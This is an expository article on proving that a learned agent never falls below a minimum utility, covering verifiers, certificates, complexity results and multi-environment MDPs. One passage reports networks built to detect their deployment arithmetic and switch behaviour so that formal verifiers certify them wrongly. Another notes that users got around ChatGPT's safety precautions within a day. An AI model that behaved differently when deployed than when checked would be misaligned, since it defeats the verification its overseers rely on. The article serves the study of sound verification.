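# Proving that a learned agent never falls below a minimum utility

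## What does it mean to certify a utility floor?

A learned agent is a program that acts by a rule learned in training rather than written by hand. The rule is usually a neural network, and its behaviour in untested situations is hard to predict. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about what programs do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and then combining the lemmas. The earliest work Albarghouthi knows of that encoded a neural network as constraints for a solver dates from 2010.

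To certify a utility floor is to prove that an agent scores at least a certain amount in every situation within a stated range. Turing could state exactly what his routine should compute, but nobody can do that for most tasks people give to neural networks, since there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat or of a good translation from English to Hindi. People can often write down a partial requirement, though, such as a minimum score.

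### The statement to prove

A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The environment set E contains all the situations over which the guarantee should hold. A member e of E may be as small as one camera image or as large as a world in which the agent acts for thousands of steps. The utility U(π, e) is a number that measures how well the policy does in e, and the utility floor τ is the minimum the agent must reach. The verification problem takes one given policy and asks whether

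for every e in E, U(π, e) ≥ τ.

The policy is fixed throughout. (Whether any policy in some class meets the floor is a separate question, the existence problem.)

Much of the literature on neural networks studies this statement under other names. The most-studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the label a classifier gives it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as "for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0", where D is a small neighbourhood of one input and f measures the original label's lead over each rival. That is a utility floor with τ = 0. In Albarghouthi's example from aircraft collision avoidance, a network scores each possible manoeuvre and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's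 own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. If utility is defined as 1,500 minus that score, the requirement is again a floor at zero, except that the inequality is strict.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) model the environment of an agent that acts over many steps. The environment has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function that takes the history so far and the next action and returns the set of states that may follow. Because several states may follow, the same agent can have many possible runs in the same environment. An achievement task requires every run to pass through a goal state, and a maintenance task requires every run to avoid the bad states. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, both tasks require a utility floor of 1.

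### A running example

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with these units, so the function it computes is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

Suppose that one number x between 0 and 1 describes the environment (how wet a road is, say) and that the trained agent's utility is

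U(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6),

with a floor of τ = 0.7. The formula already combines the agent's choice, the environment's response and the scoring. In a real case those are separate objects, and somebody has to compose them.

This can be checked by hand. Up to x = 0.5, both units output zero and the utility is 1. Between 0.5 and 0.6, only the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) is active, so U(x) = 2 − 2x. Beyond 0.6, both units are active and U(x) = 2x − 0.4. U is linear on each interval, so it reaches its minimum at an endpoint. The utilities at x = 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 are 1, 1, 0.8 and 1.6, so the minimum is 0.8, at x = 0.6, and the agent passes by a margin of 0.1.

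Listing the pieces and checking their corners becomes impractical as networks grow, mainly because adding inputs multiplies the pieces. With a single input and a single layer, n units give at most n + 1 pieces, and a computer could check thousands of them quickly. With more inputs, the creases between pieces become planes that cut across one another. A single layer of 1,000 units with ten inputs can divide the input space into more than 10²³ regions, and with no limit on the number of inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns. Albarghouthi attributes the difficulty to the "either/or" that each ReLU contributes. Once every unit is known to be on or off, only linear constraints remain, and algorithms can solve these in polynomial time.

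### Three weaker statements

If we raise the floor to 0.85 without changing the agent, the agent fails because its utility drops below 0.85 for every x between 0.575 and 0.625. Yet if x is equally likely to fall anywhere in [0, 1], the agent's average utility is 1.07 and its chance of passing is 95%. Five evenly spaced tests, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, also all give a utility of 1 or higher. These results are reassuring, but they don't establish that the agent meets the floor for every x.

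If an agent meets the floor in every environment in the set, then under any distribution over that set, its average utility is at or above the floor and it meets the floor with probability 1. It also passes any test drawn from the set. Meeting one of these weaker conditions for a particular distribution or test does not guarantee that the agent meets the floor everywhere.

Some researchers think that the worst case is the wrong thing to ask for. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and proposes instead that the property hold with probability at least 1 − ε under a stated distribution of inputs. Similarly, in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train for robustness to most perturbations of the data rather than all, because training against the worst perturbation can reduce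 ordinary performance too much. The field also uses the word "guarantee" for probabilistic claims. Under guaranteed safety by design, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

The choice between the two seems to depend on where the environments come from. If x is drawn at random from a known, stable distribution, an engineer can compare a 5% failure probability with other risks. If someone who wants the agent to fail can choose x, they will choose 0.6. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point for systems that people actively try to break, and adds that distributions shift even without an adversary. A million safe miles suggest that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles,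 but only on roads like the ones it drove on, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

Success in every environment tried is the weakest of the three when nothing links those environments to the untested ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers an agent with a bounded context, meaning that it reads only a limited stretch of recent symbols, and constructs variants that behave identically in every context but one. A black-box verifier, which sees the agent's inputs and outputs but not its weights, must therefore try every context before it can conclude that the agent is safe. The construction is artificial, but real testing faces the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

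### Verifiers, certificates and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that takes the policy, the environment set and the floor, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every agent for which it returns "true" meets the floor. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "true" for every agent that meets the floor. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues note that an ordinary search for failing inputs is complete in this sense, provided that it runs the network as deployed and returns "true" whenever it finds nothing. Soundness is the property that matters for safety. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for an agent that meets the floor, and with loose enough bounds it does so even for the running example.

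Loose bounds come from relaxation, which replaces a network's exact behaviour with simpler constraints that the exact behaviour always satisfies. Albarghouthi uses the example of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped unit that linear constraints cannot capture exactly. For inputs between 0 and 1, a relaxation can allow any output from 0.5 to 0.73. The true value is always in that range, so a floor that holds for everything in the relaxed set also holds for the network. A floor that fails somewhere in the relaxed set may still hold for the network, because the failure may depend on an output that the real unit never produces.

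A counterexample is an environment in which the policy falls below the floor. For the floor of 0.85, x = 0.6 is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by evaluating U once. A certificate is a checkable object that establishes the guarantee. For the floor of 0.7, the list of three pieces with the utilities at their ends is a certificate. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that checking a counterexample only requires running the network, whereas showing that none exists requires a proof, which can be long. The same paper explains why certificates are still worth the trouble. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and verifying them is usually impractical, so it is better to have them print a proof that a small, simple checker can go through, because then one has to trust only the checker.

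In practice, verifiers try to prove a property by searching for an input that violates it, and the property holds if they can show that no such input exists (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

### What the guarantee rests on

A proof of a utility floor is a proof about U, E and the description of the world used to compute U. Dalrymple and colleagues base their framework on this, combining a specification of what is acceptable, a world model that describes what the agent's outputs lead to, and a verifier that relates the two. Without a world model, one can prove things about the agent's outputs but not about their consequences.

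The utility function can be wrong, so an agent may meet the floor and still do something its owners hate. Albarghouthi reports that a number of people in the field, himself included, consider specification harder than verification. For example, it took an expert in collision avoidance to think of the aircraft property, and a whole list of such properties still does not cover every scenario.

The environment set can be too small. If the agent in the running example also responds to fog, but x measures only water on the road, the proof does not cover fog.

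The model can be wrong too. Suppose the utility beyond 0.5 actually falls at a rate of 4 instead of 2. Then the utility at x = 0.6 is 0.6, and the agent misses its floor of 0.7 even though every line of the hand proof follows from the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues bound this risk over a run of n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that bound is about 37%. They also address the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model merely makes them explicit. That seems right, but the proof still depends on those assumptions, and making them explicit doesn't make them true.

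A proof about an agent also depends on a model of the computer that runs it. Verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order and precision of operations can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and switch their behaviour in a particular deployment environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, because the proofs bounded the theoretical network and not the deployed one.

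### Complexity classes

Computational complexity theory classifies problems, including the verifier's, by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Problems are usually considered feasible if this growth is polynomial (n², n³) and infeasible if it is exponential (2ⁿ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the gap with an example. Euclid's algorithm decides whether two numbers share a factor in at most five steps per decimal digit, so 2,000 steps are enough for 400-digit numbers. But probably nobody could factorise some numbers of about that length, even with all the computers and algorithms now available.

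| Class | What places a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Do two whole numbers share a factor? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Can some assignment of true and false to its variables make a logical formula true? |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | Is a logical formula true under every assignment? |
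| Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | It has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …", with x and y short and the rest quick to check | Can one fix half the variables so that the formula is true whatever the other half are? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Is a formula true when "there is" and "for every" alternate any number of times? |
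| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length, which takes exponential time to check | Can three colours colour a huge network of points, given only a small circuit that describes it, so that no two linked points match? |
| Undecidable (not a class of solvable problems) | No algorithm gives the right answer on every instance | Will a given program ever stop? |

P lies inside both NP and coNP. These lie inside Σ₂ᵖ, which lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP. NP is provably smaller than NEXP. Nearly everyone expects that P differs from NP, but this remains unproven. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to its meaning in "complete verifier."

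Problems about agents occur at most of these levels. Laurence and colleagues show that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether an agent that reacts only to the current state can succeed in a non-deterministic environment with memory. Iain Stewart finds that some design problems with longer runs are NEXP-complete. Checking a given ReLU network has the form of a coNP problem, because one failing input is enough to prove that the agent fails. Papers on networks often call this task NP-complete because they phrase it as the search for a failing input.

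*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that no general procedure can verify that an agent always conforms to a set of rules when the agent may be an arbitrary program. That result does not apply to the running example, or to any single pass through a ReLU network of fixed size. Such a network has no open-ended loops and only finitely many on/off patterns, so checking them all would in principle show whether the floor holds.

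A hardness result is also a worst-case statement, but over agents rather than environments. Complexity theory measures an algorithm by its longest running time on any input of a given size. Since network verification is NP-hard, every correct algorithm is slow on some networks unless P equals NP, but the result does not identify which ones. The running example belongs to an NP-hard family, yet it took only one paragraph of school algebra. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes both the hardness and the rapid recent gains in what verifiers can handle, and the two are consistent. They do not show that ordinary networks must be easy, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observe that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions about which instances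 come up, and for trained agents it is not obvious what those assumptions should be.

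## Is checking an agent harder than showing that a good one exists?

The verification problem is to check one given policy, and the existence problem is to show that a class of policies contains a good one. Neither is always harder. Verification is sometimes easier because there is nothing to search for. In other cases, existence is easier to prove because one good policy is enough, and whoever writes the proof can pick a simple one.

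### Three claims about one floor

Let Π be the class of policies under consideration and π₀ the trained policy. Three different claims about a floor τ use nearly the same words:

- Every environment has a good policy: for every e in E, there is a π in Π with U(π, e) ≥ τ.
- One policy is good in every environment: there is a π in Π such that, for every e in E, U(π, e) ≥ τ.
- This policy is good in every environment: for every e in E, U(π₀, e) ≥ τ.

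If π₀ belongs to Π, a proof that π₀ is good in every environment also proves that Π contains such a policy, and therefore that each environment has a good policy. Neither implication holds in reverse, because Π may contain a policy that is good everywhere even if π₀ is not, and the good policy may differ between environments.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. Its utility is 1 if it finds the prize and 0 if it doesn't.

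| Policy | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin (expected utility) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In each world, some policy gets a utility of 1, but every fixed choice gets 0 in one of the worlds. Choosing a door by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected utility of 1/2. No other gamble does better, because an agent that opens the left door with probability p has an expected utility of p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these is at most 1/2. The guarantee covers only the average over tosses, since the agent still gets either 0 or 1 on any one occasion.

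Every environment can have a good policy even when no single policy is good in all of them, because the agent may have to commit before it can find out which environment it is in. If a lamp lights up above the correct door, the policy "open the lit door" scores 1 in both worlds. A second attempt would help just as much, because the agent could open the left door and, if it found nothing, open the right one.

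### Agent design: existence can be harder

In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*, Wooldridge (2000) studied whether, for a given environment and task, there is an agent that acts over many steps and is certain to succeed. He proved that this existence problem is PSPACE-complete in its most general form, for both achievement and maintenance tasks. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart later fixed a flaw in Wooldridge's limit on the length of runs and identified which features of the problem make it hard.

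Stewart uses the same kind of history-dependent environment as Laurence and colleagues, and a polynomial-time program computes the possible next states. The agent can be any function from histories to actions, and each run has at most b actions. The value of b, rather than its number of digits, counts towards the problem's size, so a run is never much longer than the problem's description.

The existence question is whether there is a first action such that, for every response of the environment, there is a second action such that, for every response, and so on for b rounds. Stewart compares this to asking whether one player has a winning strategy in a game. An algorithm can explore the tree of possible moves one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory, so polynomial memory is enough, though the search may take exponential time. To prove hardness, Stewart translates alternating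 computations into environments. An alternating computation has steps at which some branch must accept and steps at which every branch must accept. Alternating computations that run in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In the translation, the agent's actions correspond to the "some branch" steps and the environment's responses to the "every branch" steps.

Checking a given agent in the same model is in coNP, provided that the agent also computes each action in polynomial time. If the agent fails, it fails in some run of at most b actions, and that run is a short counterexample. One can confirm the failure in polynomial time by replaying the run, computing the agent's action at each step and checking that the environment's program allows the state that follows. Existence is therefore the harder problem unless coNP equals PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects.

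Stewart's classification by numbers of states and actions, which is the same for both kinds of task, shows where the difficulty comes from. Each problem is complete for the class shown, except in the trivial row.

| States | Actions | Runs of up to b actions | Runs of up to 2ᵇ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | trivial | trivial |
| 2 | 1 | P | exponential time |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP | NEXP |
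| 3 or more | 1 | coNP | coNEXP |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE | exponential memory |

With two states, one of which is the goal, every unfinished run looks the same to the agent, so its strategy is just a list of b actions, and a good list is a short proof that a good agent exists. With one action, there is essentially only one agent, so asking whether a good one exists is the same as checking that one. This case also shows that checking is coNP-complete in this model. With three states and two actions, deciding whether a good agent exists is already as hard as in the general case, so keeping the environment small is unlikely to make the problem easy.

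The difficulty depends on the alternation between the agent's choices and the environment's. In a deterministic environment, each action has one result, so a given agent produces a single run, and replaying that run checks the agent in polynomial time. Laurence and colleagues report that the existence problem is still NP-complete there. Stewart also covers "optimistic" design, which requires only that some run reach the goal. The question is then whether there is an agent for which there is a successful run, with no "for every" condition, and its complexity also drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

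Temporal logic has a similar gap. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Checking a given system against an LTL requirement takes polynomial space (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, 2022). Synthesis, which asks for a system that meets the requirement whatever its environment does, is complete for doubly exponential time. The worst case may be a poor guide to practice, though. Synthesis for LTL over finite runs is also complete for doubly exponential time, but it has tools that scale well, and *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) describes it as a success story. Stewart expected even PSPACE-complete problems to be out of reach of the heuristic methods that cope with many large NP-complete ones.

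### How checking becomes PSPACE-complete or undecidable

Stewart also lists the verification problem from Wooldridge and Dunne (2001), *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, as PSPACE-complete. This is compatible with the coNP bound above, because that bound assumes three conditions that other formulations of the problem may not meet: the agent computes each action quickly, runs are short relative to the problem description, and it is quick to tell whether a finished run was a success. For instance, if judging a single run is PSPACE-complete, then so is checking an agent that has only one run.

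Long runs have the same effect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* considers an agent that reads only its L most recent symbols, each a number from 0 to B. It proves that deciding whether the agent ever makes a dangerous request is PSPACE-complete, even though the verifier knows the agent's program, the program runs in polynomial time, and there is one starting input and no randomness. In the proof, these L symbols hold a snapshot of a computer with limited memory. In each round, the agent works out one more symbol of the next snapshot from three neighbouring symbols of the current one. It makes the dangerous request only if the computer accepts its input, so predicting the request is as hard as predicting the computation. An unsafe agent still has a failing run, but that run can be exponentially long, so it no longer serves as a short counterexample.

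The same paper includes a much simpler agent that requests the same harmless program every round and adds 1 to a number. A verifier that can only simulate this agent has to wait about B rounds before the number repeats. With 64-bit numbers and a billion rounds per second, that takes more than 580 years. Anyone who reads the agent's rule can see at once that it never requests any other program.

The difficulty of checking also depends on how the system is described. Checking a requirement in computation tree logic, another temporal logic, is P-complete if the description lists all the system's states, but PSPACE-complete if it gives the system as programs running side by side (*The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs*).

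With no limit on the length of runs, the design problems become undecidable. Stewart suggests a proof from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. The environment can simulate the program for as many steps as the history is long, and enter the goal state (or, for a maintenance task, the bad state) once the program stops. This construction needs only one action, so the agent has no choices and checking it is also undecidable.

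The same difficulty arises when the agent is a neural network. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, proves that it is undecidable whether a ReLU network agent and its environment satisfy requirements about which states they can reach. The problem becomes decidable if the requirements cover only a bounded number of steps, but it is still PSPACE-hard.

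### With a safe default, checking can be harder

Suppose an agent can always do nothing, and doing nothing meets the minimum utility in every environment. Then it is easy to prove that a good agent exists, since the policy that never acts is one. But this doesn't make the trained agent any easier to check, because it follows a different policy.

Checking an agent can be harder than showing that a good one exists. For example, a delivery robot could use a ReLU network g to decide whether to move, staying parked on input x if g(x) ≥ 0 and driving off if g(x) < 0. Parking always has utility 1, driving always has utility 0, and the floor is 1. A good policy exists, because a robot that always stays parked meets the floor. But the robot that uses g meets the floor exactly when g(x) ≥ 0 for every input x, and deciding whether this holds is coNP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

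Under a maintenance task, an agent that stops at once never enters a bad state unless it starts in one, so researchers who study agent design have to rule this out explicitly. Laurence and colleagues forbid agents to halt of their own accord, and in their proof for maintenance tasks a forbidden action leads straight to the bad state. Stewart's definition lets an agent stop, but his proofs for maintenance tasks consider only agents that keep acting. Without such a rule, solving the PSPACE-complete maintenance problem would only require checking whether the first state is bad.

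The argument has a limited reach, because it only works for floors that inaction can meet. A parked robot hits nobody, but it also delivers nothing. If the floor requires a delivery within the hour on every route, the parked robot fails and somebody has to find a policy that succeeds. Requirements to avoid harm often have a safe default, while requirements to achieve something usually don't. (A known safe default is also useful when an agent is running, since a controller can switch to it.)

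### A class with one member

In the robot example, it was easy to show that a good policy exists because the class of policies included one that keeps the robot parked. Someone who both poses the problem and chooses the class can exclude that policy.

When the policy class Π is part of the input, deciding whether it contains a good policy is, in general, at least as hard as checking a given policy. Any verification problem, with a policy π₀, an environment set E and a floor τ, becomes an existence problem if Π contains only π₀, because a good policy then exists in Π exactly when π₀ is good. An algorithm that solves the existence problem for every class one can describe therefore also solves every verification problem.

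This is consistent with the safe-default argument, in which the class was fixed in advance and known to contain a good policy. A general algorithm for deciding existence must also handle classes that may not contain one. Whether existence is the easier problem therefore depends on which policies are allowed and whether one of them is already known to work.

A class given as a list of k policies adds little difficulty, since k checks answer the question. The problem gets harder when a short description stands for a very large class. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) gives an example with robots that move on a grid in a single known, deterministic environment. Without a limit on running time, even checking whether a given team finishes its task is intractable, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

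Wareham then requires teams to finish within a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the grid and the controllers, so one can check a team by running it. Design is also easy if all the robots must share one controller and a library lists the complete controllers, because one can try each in turn. If the library lists only parts for building a controller, design is intractable, even for robots without memory. Picking two types of complete controller for a team is also intractable, at least partly because two types can fill the starting squares of n robots in 2ⁿ ways.

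A large number of candidates alone doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Wareham gives the example of minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The number of possible trees can be exponential, yet an algorithm can find a minimum one in polynomial time by using the problem's structure. His intractability results rest on proofs that the design problems have no such algorithm in general, and he warns that further restrictions on the robots or their surroundings might make one possible.

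### Policies of limited size

An agent that chooses its actions from the whole history may need a program of exponential length, so anyone who wants to build one will care whether a policy with a short description exists. Laurence and colleagues study reactive agents, which look only at the current state. Such an agent is a table with one action per state, so writing it down takes about |E| log |A| bits, where |E| is here the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

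The existence question is then whether there is a table such that every run that follows it reaches the goal. This question is in Σ₂ᵖ because the table and the run are both short, and checking whether the run follows the table and reaches the goal takes polynomial time. By the same reasoning, Σ₂ᵖ also contains the question of whether there are weights of at most N bits such that the utility is at least τ for every input, as long as the inputs are short and the utility is quick to compute.

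To show that the problem is also hard for Σ₂ᵖ, Laurence and colleagues start from a logical formula with two sets of variables. The agent visits a state for each variable xᵢ, and its action there sets xᵢ to true or false. The environment then sets a variable yᵢ. The agent reaches the goal if the finished assignment makes the formula true. Because the agent sees only the current state, it must in effect fix all the x values before it learns any y values.

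For the formula "x₂ has the same value as y₁", an agent with memory always wins, because it waits for y₁ and copies it. A reactive agent can't always win, because the state in which it sets x₂ looks the same whatever y₁ was, so it has to choose without knowing y₁. Memory lets each choice depend on everything that happened before. This restores the long alternation of "there is" and "for every", which puts the problem back in PSPACE. For any fixed k, letting the agent see only the last k states instead of just the current one doesn't change the complexity class from the reactive case.

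Limiting the size of the policy makes the existence problem easier, from PSPACE-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Existence is still harder than checking if Σ₂ᵖ is larger than coNP, as most complexity theorists believe. With this limit, a negative answer rules out only reactive agents, and an agent with more memory might still succeed.

### What an existence proof says about the trained agent

A proof that some policy meets the floor doesn't show that training has found it. Suppose the prize was behind the left door in 90% of the training worlds. "Always open the left door" scores 0.9 on average and the coin toss scores 0.5, so a training method that rewards average utility will favor the left-door policy, even though its worst case is 0. The coin toss still guarantees an expected 1/2, but the trained agent doesn't use it. More training on the same worlds would only reinforce that choice.

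If no policy in the class meets the floor, then no trained agent from that class does either, so there is no point in trying to verify one. The designer has to lower the floor, give the agent better information, or allow a wider class of policies. A failed check, however, rules out only the policy that was checked. In the two-door case, putting the prize on the right shows that the agent that always goes left fails, but it doesn't show that the coin toss fails.

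Some existence proofs also construct the policy, as the synthesis tools for temporal logic do. The owner can then deploy that policy, which the proof already covers, instead of the trained one. Other proofs establish only that a suitable policy exists. Laurence and colleagues warn that a policy with perfect recall may need too much memory, or too much computation per step, for anyone to implement. In that case the trained agent may be the only one available, and somebody still has to check it.

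## How does the description of the environments change the difficulty?

A set of environments can be described by a list of three simulators, a range of friction values for a road, or only a table of measurements. The type of description can greatly change how much effort it takes to check the same agent, or to show that a good one exists.

### Markov decision processes

Most results on this question use Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a random environment. An MDP has finitely many states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward and moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), regardless of what happened earlier. Its return is the sum of its rewards, either over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or over infinitely many steps. In the infinite case, the reward at step t is multiplied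 by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

When each environment e is an MDP, U(π, e) is the expected return of policy π in e. A utility floor is a lower bound on this expected return that holds in every environment, so the return from a single run can still be below the floor.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation, which may fit several states. A robot might know what its camera shows but not which of two identical corridors it is in.

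### A list of environments

Suppose E is a list of n MDPs with the same states and actions but different probabilities, all written out in tables. Checking a policy is easy if the policy is memoryless (reactive, as Laurence and colleagues call it). Once the policy is fixed there are no choices left, and the expected return V(s) from each state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy, P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. That is one linear equation per state. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, give the solution in matrix form as V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. A verifier solves one such system per environment and compares the value at the starting state with τ, all in polynomial time. If the policy has a memory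 with m settings, pairs of state and setting take the place of the states, and there are m times as many equations. The policy can even be a neural network, as long as there are few enough states to run it on each of them.

Finding one policy for the whole list is harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that amounts to repeating the two-door game forever. From the start, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The two environments differ in which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows its environment gets 4.74. The best memoryless policy for both environments is to toss a coin every time, which yields 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which state it reaches, and choose the right action from then on, which yields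 4.29 in both environments. To meet a floor of 4 in both, the agent therefore has to use memory to identify its environment.

An algorithm can find a best policy for a single MDP in polynomial time. A list of possible MDPs is called a multi-environment MDP, and *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) reports that finding the best worst-case policy for one over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. The policy has to account for everything the agent might learn about its environment, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

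One might expect the problem to get worse still if the agent can't see the state either. In terms of complexity classes, it doesn't. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, consider a list of n POMDPs and ask whether some policy reaches a given expected return in all of them within k steps. They prove that this is PSPACE-complete, as it already was for a single POMDP. (The horizon k counts towards the problem's size as b does in Stewart's model. For infinite runs, computing the exact value is undecidable even with one POMDP.)

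The difficulty in Brice and colleagues' proof is that the agent may have to randomise. In one of their examples, the best action depends on which of two states the agent starts in, and a coin toss between the two best actions guarantees only 0.5. A coin toss between two other actions guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action from either state. To limit the randomness, they treat each deterministic policy as a point whose n coordinates are its expected returns in the n environments. Randomising between policies gives a weighted average of their points. By Carathéodory's theorem, if any policy achieves the minimum utility in all n environments, so does a random choice among at most n deterministic policies. They also built a practical algorithm, which still takes exponential time in the worst case but clearly outperforms the earlier one on standard benchmarks.

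### Which restrictions help

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, looked for restricted POMDPs that remain easier when one environment becomes a list. These are the classes for the finite-horizon existence problem:

| What the agent can use | One environment | A list of environments |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | P | PSPACE-complete |
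| No observations at all | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial observations, with no chance after the start | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial observations in general | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only the latest observation and the time | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

As in Stewart's two-state environments, a deterministic policy for an agent that observes nothing is a list of actions, so a lottery over n such lists is a short proof. Bovy and colleagues use a more general condition. Having several environments adds little difficulty if drawing one at random, without telling the agent which, always gives a single problem of the same restricted kind. This condition holds for agents that observe nothing, and for deterministic environments, where the draw can become part of the random starting state. It fails for ordinary MDPs, because an agent that sees the state but not which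 environment was drawn is in a POMDP. The problem is PSPACE-complete even if the environments differ only in how likely a sensor is to reveal the true state.

The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that amount to asking whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. It lies between NP and PSPACE. Here the unknown numbers are the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. With one environment, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so a table of actions is a short proof. With several, the agent may need to randomize with exact probabilities, which can be irrational. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, the worst case is always one of two extreme environments, and the best memoryless policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.732), which a table of fractions cannot represent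 exactly.

Checking a policy remains easy in all of these cases, as long as it is written as a table or a small controller. So for an explicit list of environments, the gap in difficulty between checking a given policy and deciding whether any policy meets the minimum utility is about as large as it can be.

A short list helps only if the floor is at the very top. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) take the utility to be the probability of success. They ask whether, for every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. One of their illustrations is a pack of 52 cards with one duplicate added. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it names the duplicate. The longer it looks, the closer its chance of being right comes to 1, but it never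 gets there. (If a card is missing instead, an agent that waits until it has seen 51 different cards is right with probability 1.)

This value-1 problem is PSPACE-complete in general and takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments. In POMDPs it is undecidable. The difference seems to arise because the environment never changes during a run, so once the agent has ruled one out, it stays ruled out. Suilen calls this property monotonic information gain. An agent in a POMDP, by contrast, can lose track of the state again. For a floor below 1, Chatterjee and colleagues note that even with two environments, it is NP-hard to decide approximately whether one policy can reach a given probability of success in both. Their algorithm for any number of environments uses doubly exponential memory.

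### Short descriptions of long lists

If the environments are given as a list, polynomial time means polynomial in the length of the list, so an algorithm can still be slow when the list is very long. Suppose 30 yes-or-no settings describe the world (ice on the road, fog, worn tyres and so on). These settings produce more than a billion environments, but a short program that turns the settings into an MDP describes them all. Solving one linear system per environment is no longer polynomial in the length of this succinct description.

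There is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Any propositional formula can be turned into an environment whose settings are the formula's variables and whose reward is 1 if the settings make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The policy has no choices to make, and it meets a floor of 1 exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete. If each individual environment is small, a combination of settings that makes the policy fail is a short counterexample, so checking a memoryless policy is in coNP.

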